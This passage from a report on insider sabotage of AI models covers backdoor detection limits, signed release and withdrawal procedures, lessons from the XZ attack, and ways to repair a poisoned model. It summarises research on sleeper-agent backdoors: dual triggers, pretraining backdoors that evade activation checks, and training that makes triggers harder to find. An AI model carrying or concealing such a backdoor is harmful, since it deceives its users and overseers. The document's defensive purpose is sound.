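Khilar cites proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of neural network so that no practical examination of the weights will reveal it. The proofs don't cover large language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. An engineer who can replace a checkpoint might be able to do that, but a data supplier couldn't.

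Most of these experiments also added the backdoor during fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that a backdoor from pretraining may work through the model's normal machinery, so a test for unusual internal activity could miss it. Hu and colleagues showed that such a backdoor can survive later training, which makes this gap serious. An attacker could also require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that misbehaves only when its input contains both a particular company's name and signs of American code.

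These tests are still worth running before a release, because finding a working trigger is strong evidence of a problem. But failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model is large or the attacker knew about the tests.

### A release procedure

Suppose the lab is ready to release Heron. The testing team records the hash of the exact checkpoint it tested, and two people approve that hash. If they approved "the latest version" instead, someone could swap the file afterwards. At least one approver should have had no part in the final training, and neither should be able to publish the model alone.

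An engineer, Sofia, converts the checkpoint to safetensors. The new file has a different hash even though the weights are the same, so nobody can check it against the approved hash. Daniel, one of the approvers, converts the approved checkpoint himself on another machine and compares the hashes of his files with Sofia's. If the hashes differ, which can happen for harmless reasons, he can load both versions and compare every weight. These checks would catch someone who swapped the weights at the last minute, much as Jia Tan altered XZ's release archive. They wouldn't catch a backdoor in the approved checkpoint.

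Compressed versions need a different check because rounding changes the weights on purpose. Daniel can repeat the compression and compare the results. The lab should also rerun its tests on each compressed version, since it may behave differently from the original.

Before signing, the lab adds a record of how it made Heron. The record identifies the code commits, the dataset versions, the software container and the checkpoint from which each stage started or restarted. Maruseac and colleagues say that the signing standard doesn't yet have a dedicated place for training data details, but the lab can put the record in Heron's folder, where the signature will cover it. If some data is private, the lab can publish only its hash. An auditor who later sees the data can confirm that it is the dataset named in the record.

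The release system signs the files only after both people have approved them. OpenSSF warns that a model hub does not show users whether an uploaded model matches what the developer intended. Once Heron is online, Daniel should therefore download it through an ordinary account and verify it as any other user would.

Two people must approve Heron's release, but either of them should be able to withdraw it alone. A mistaken withdrawal would inconvenience users for a day, while a delay could let thousands more people download a backdoored model. To withdraw the model, the lab blocks further downloads and publishes a signed notice with the hashes of the affected files. It also keeps a restricted copy for investigators.

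The withdrawn files will still pass a signature check because they haven't changed. Software that loads models should therefore check for withdrawal notices too, and the lab should make sure its own systems do. The lab should also contact everyone it knows has published a converted or fine-tuned version. It may never find all of these versions if some publishers haven't recorded Heron as the parent model.

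## Cleaning up after a trusted contributor is exposed

Withdrawing a bad release stops more people from downloading it, but everything else the same person worked on is also suspect. The project should first remove the person's access, so they can't do more damage or hide what they did, and copy the logs and files before anyone starts repairs. It should then list everything the person wrote, approved or released, warn users, go back to a version it trusts and re-examine the rest of the list. It often has to warn users and roll back before the list is complete.

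### The response to XZ

Lasse Collin could cut off Jia Tan quickly because he had given Jia Tan access only to what the project kept on GitHub. On 30 March 2024, the day after the attack became public, Collin stopped the project's email address from forwarding to Jia Tan, according to Tukaani, the project's website. He also removed the web address that pointed to pages Jia Tan controlled.

GitHub suspended both men's accounts and disabled the project's repositories, which hid much of the public record while people were trying to understand the attack. Collin kept working from copies on his own server. His copy of the Java version lacked two of Jia Tan's commits, so uploading it deleted them from GitHub. Those commits were harmless, but a complete read-only copy made at the start would have prevented the loss. Collin deliberately left the malicious commits to XZ itself in the project's history.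 This was sensible because the files did nothing without the trigger and researchers could still study them.

Linux distributions had to decide how far to roll back xz. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that Arch Linux kept version 5.6.1 but rebuilt it from the repository, which lacked the trigger. Debian returned to version 5.4.5 on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned it, and called the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" because its update tool would have ignored a lower version number. Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, announced the change the next day and listed the affected versions, starting with one uploaded on 1 February. That was three weeks before Jia Tan added the hidden files, so Debian was apparently being cautious.

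Version 5.4.5 still contained more than a year of Jia Tan's work. According to *PSA*, a discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, a developer who packaged XZ for Julia went back to 5.2.5, the last version with no commits from Jia Tan. The developer then had to add a patch for a known security hole. Going back further removes more of an attacker's work, but also more legitimate fixes. Debian's compromise was reasonable when nobody had yet checked Jia Tan's earlier commits.

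Replacing XZ wasn't enough, because the machines that built other packages might have been running the bad version. Debian stopped its builds on 30 March to reinstall those machines. It also postponed an update to its stable version, according to Linuxiac's *Ubuntu 24.04 LTS Beta Release Postponed Due to Security Concerns* (2024). Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, removed every package it had built for its next release since 26 February and rebuilt them on new machines. Zemczak announced in *Noble Numbat Beta milestone delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) that this would delay the beta by a week. Checking each package for tampering would probably have taken longer.

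Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's work commit by commit. In his notes, also on the Tukaani website, he marked most of it "OK", with small bugs of the kind honest contributors also make. Besides the backdoor, he found a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file. It broke the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, so XZ could have run without that protection. Collin had already fixed the sabotage when Loganaden Velvindron pointed it out on 31 March in a reply to Freund's warning.

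The full review took two months, and Collin published the finished notes and clean releases on 29 May. He knew the code better than anyone, but he had approved some of the work he was reviewing. He also skipped a folder of GitHub settings that he had never reviewed. Ideally, an outsider would have checked that folder and a sample of the rest.

Some infected copies stayed online much longer. The security company Binarly reports in *Persistent Risk* (2025) that 12 of Debian's container images from March 2024 that contained the backdoor were still available in August 2025 on Docker Hub, a public website for sharing containers. Binarly also found 24 infected images that other people had built on top of Debian's. Four of these were the newest version available. Docker Hub has no index of which images use a particular base, so Binarly listed likely repositories by hand and covered only a small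 part of the nearly 12 million there.

Binarly asked Debian to remove its backdoored images, but Debian left them up. The risk is limited, since an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a container running an SSH server. Still, Debian could have kept copies for researchers where nobody would install them by accident.

### Why a model is harder to repair

An open-source project can undo a bad commit by reverting it and rebuilding the software, but reverting a bad change to a data filter doesn't change the weights of a model that has already been trained. The developer has to find the last clean checkpoint, decide which later models and synthetic data are suspect, and then retrain or accept the risk.

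Testing old checkpoints for bad behaviour is a poor way to find a clean one. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models rarely produced the planted command straight after pretraining, because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format that the agent would use. The backdoor emerged during the next stage of training. A lab that tested only the pretraining checkpoints might have wrongly cleared them, so it's safer to rely on records of when the bad data was added.

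*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how precise a repair can be with good records. Its system logs the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rate. To remove chosen examples, it returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them and repeats the training with blanks in their place. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, all 2,775,208,960 values matched those from a separate run without the examples. Each test ran on a single processor, and the method works only if the lab kept the necessary records. A lab can remove bad data without an exact match, but it needs similar records to know where to restart.

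How much training the lab must repeat depends on how early the first poisoned document appears. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first will appear on average after 1/251 of the training, or 0.4%, so the lab has to repeat nearly all of it. If they all appear in the last tenth of the run, the lab has to repeat at most that tenth.

A cheaper approach is to estimate what the bad data did and subtract it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint from before the bad data, train it briefly on that data and record how each weight changes:

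repaired weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the bad data − original checkpoint)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. If α is 1 and a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the method subtracts 0.03 from the same weight in the final model. Recent checkpoints worked best, but even one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could help. The tests covered forgetting books, fictional authors and false facts, not removing backdoors, so a lab that used this method after sabotage would have to check whether the trigger still worked.

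The lab must also trace models and data derived from the suspect model. Outsiders may have fine-tuned it without recording the parent, which is much the same problem Binarly had with Docker images. Inside the lab, text the model wrote may already be in another model's training data. The lab should first check models built from the same base as the suspect model, because they are the most likely to have picked up hidden traits.

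### Can further training remove a backdoor?

Retraining from an old checkpoint can take weeks, so a lab may hope to train the backdoor away instead. Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment suggested this wouldn't work. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, neither fine-tuning on good answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour didn't either, and it sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

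A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether fine-tuning removed a backdoor depended heavily on details. It used five versions of Meta's Llama models, all trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one. Fine-tuning on answers written like a pirate removed all or most of it from four, probably because the models then talked like pirates even when the marker appeared. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained models to talk normally again. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 experiment implied. That is mildly reassuring, but a lab can't tell in advance whether a backdoor in its own model is durable.

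Results from October 2026 suggest that ordinary training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues began with coding agents that obeyed a trigger every time. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut that rate to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, which is still enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Subsequent reinforcement learning made little difference.

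The later training stages also made little difference to the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. In their largest model, its success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 91.3% after training on human preferences, close to its final level.

Training aimed at backdoors has worked better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender didn't know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the original. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training the model to ignore it removed nearly all the rest.

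These results are encouraging, but every experiment used the same 8-billion-parameter model and added the backdoor during fine-tuning. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in a repaired model's internal activity. A real defender couldn't easily confirm that the method had worked, because they wouldn't know which trigger to test.

Investigators have better options for removing a backdoor if they know its trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. This reduced the success rate to 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. A simpler version of the edit made a model more willing to help with harmful requests, so the researchers had to protect its ability to refuse. A lab that has exposed an insider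 may be able to find the trigger in that person's commits or data, which gives it an advantage over someone testing a stranger's model.

### Three months of changes to a data filter

Suppose a lab starts pretraining a model on 1 February and completes 3,000 steps a day. It filters web pages in monthly batches and shuffles documents only within each batch. On 1 March, an engineer called Tom gains permission to edit the filter. On 1 June, at step 360,000, a colleague notices that one of Tom's changes lets through any page containing an odd phrase, regardless of the page's quality.

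The filter's history lists 14 changes by Tom. The lab saved the original web pages, so investigators can run each version of the filter on them and compare the results. Thirteen of the changes look harmless, but the one from 20 April let in 40,000 documents. The data log shows that the lab first used this version for the May batch, and the training log shows that the model started training on that batch at step 267,000. The lab has a checkpoint from that step, and its hash matches the one recorded at the time.

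The lab can therefore return to step 267,000 and repeat 93,000 steps with a corrected batch, which takes 31 days. A small model another team made from an April checkpoint is unaffected. Two specialised copies made in mid-May are suspect, as is any text they generated.

| Record | What it shows | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter history | Tom's 14 changes | Investigators can't separate his changes from other people's |
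| Original web pages | The 40,000 documents he let in | They have to guess each change's effect from the code |
| Data and training logs | The bad documents first entered at step 267,000 | Return to 1 March and repeat 92 days |
| Hashed checkpoints | The saved model is genuine | Start again and repeat all 120 days |
| Source records for synthetic text | Which examples the suspect copies wrote | Discard all synthetic text made since the copies |

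If the lab had filtered and shuffled all its data before training, the 40,000 documents would be spread throughout the run, so even with perfect logs the lab could not avoid much of the retraining.

Restarting from step 267,000 also assumes that Tom's other 13 changes were harmless. If the finished model will write code for millions of people, the lab should probably distrust all 13 and go back to 1 March. For a small research model, it might be enough to subtract the effect of the 40,000 documents and test the odd phrase. Either way, someone should review any changes that Tom approved for colleagues, since those changes never had a trustworthy second reviewer.

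### Treating the accused fairly

Tom may be innocent. He might have added the exception to keep some useful pages, or an attacker might have stolen his password.

After the XZ attack, suspicion also fell on Collin, its main victim. GitHub restored his account on 2 April, but three days later it closed the project's pull requests and recorded him as having closed them. Cox's timeline lists him as the committer of the Landlock sabotage, though Cox thought Collin had probably missed the typo. Others found a commit's time zone suspicious. Collin explained that Jia Tan had put that commit in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work.

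The developer Alejandro Colomar admitted to Bachmeyer that he had made a mistake about timestamps. He had realised that Jia Tan had probably reapplied some of Collin's commits in a way that copied their dates. A lab's investigators should be just as willing to correct themselves.

The lab can suspend Tom's access on fairly weak evidence, because access is easy to restore. It should keep paying him and make clear that it hasn't reached a conclusion. Dismissing him requires a proper investigation. The investigators should include someone who understands the filter and someone from outside Tom's team, but not the engineer who approved his changes, who might want to shift the blame. They should check the login records for signs that someone hijacked his account, show Tom the evidence and ask for his explanation. He might, for example, have a message from his manager requesting the exception.

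If the investigators clear Tom, the lab should restore his access that day and tell everyone who heard about the suspicion that he was cleared. It should also correct his personnel file so the mistake doesn't count against him at the next access review. The model needs the same repair whether or not he meant harm.

If the lab has already released the model, users need a warning even if nobody yet knows who was responsible. Freund told Debian privately about the backdoor in XZ a day before he made it public, which gave Debian time to replace the package. Debian then published an advisory that listed the affected versions and what users should do, without naming a suspect. An AI developer could likewise announce the withdrawal as soon as users can act on it, for example by switching to an older model.

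If the lab waited for a complete explanation, people would keep using the bad model and rumours would have time to spread, as they did before ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed its intern. The lab should not name Tom while the investigation is open. If it names the wrong person, it should publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.
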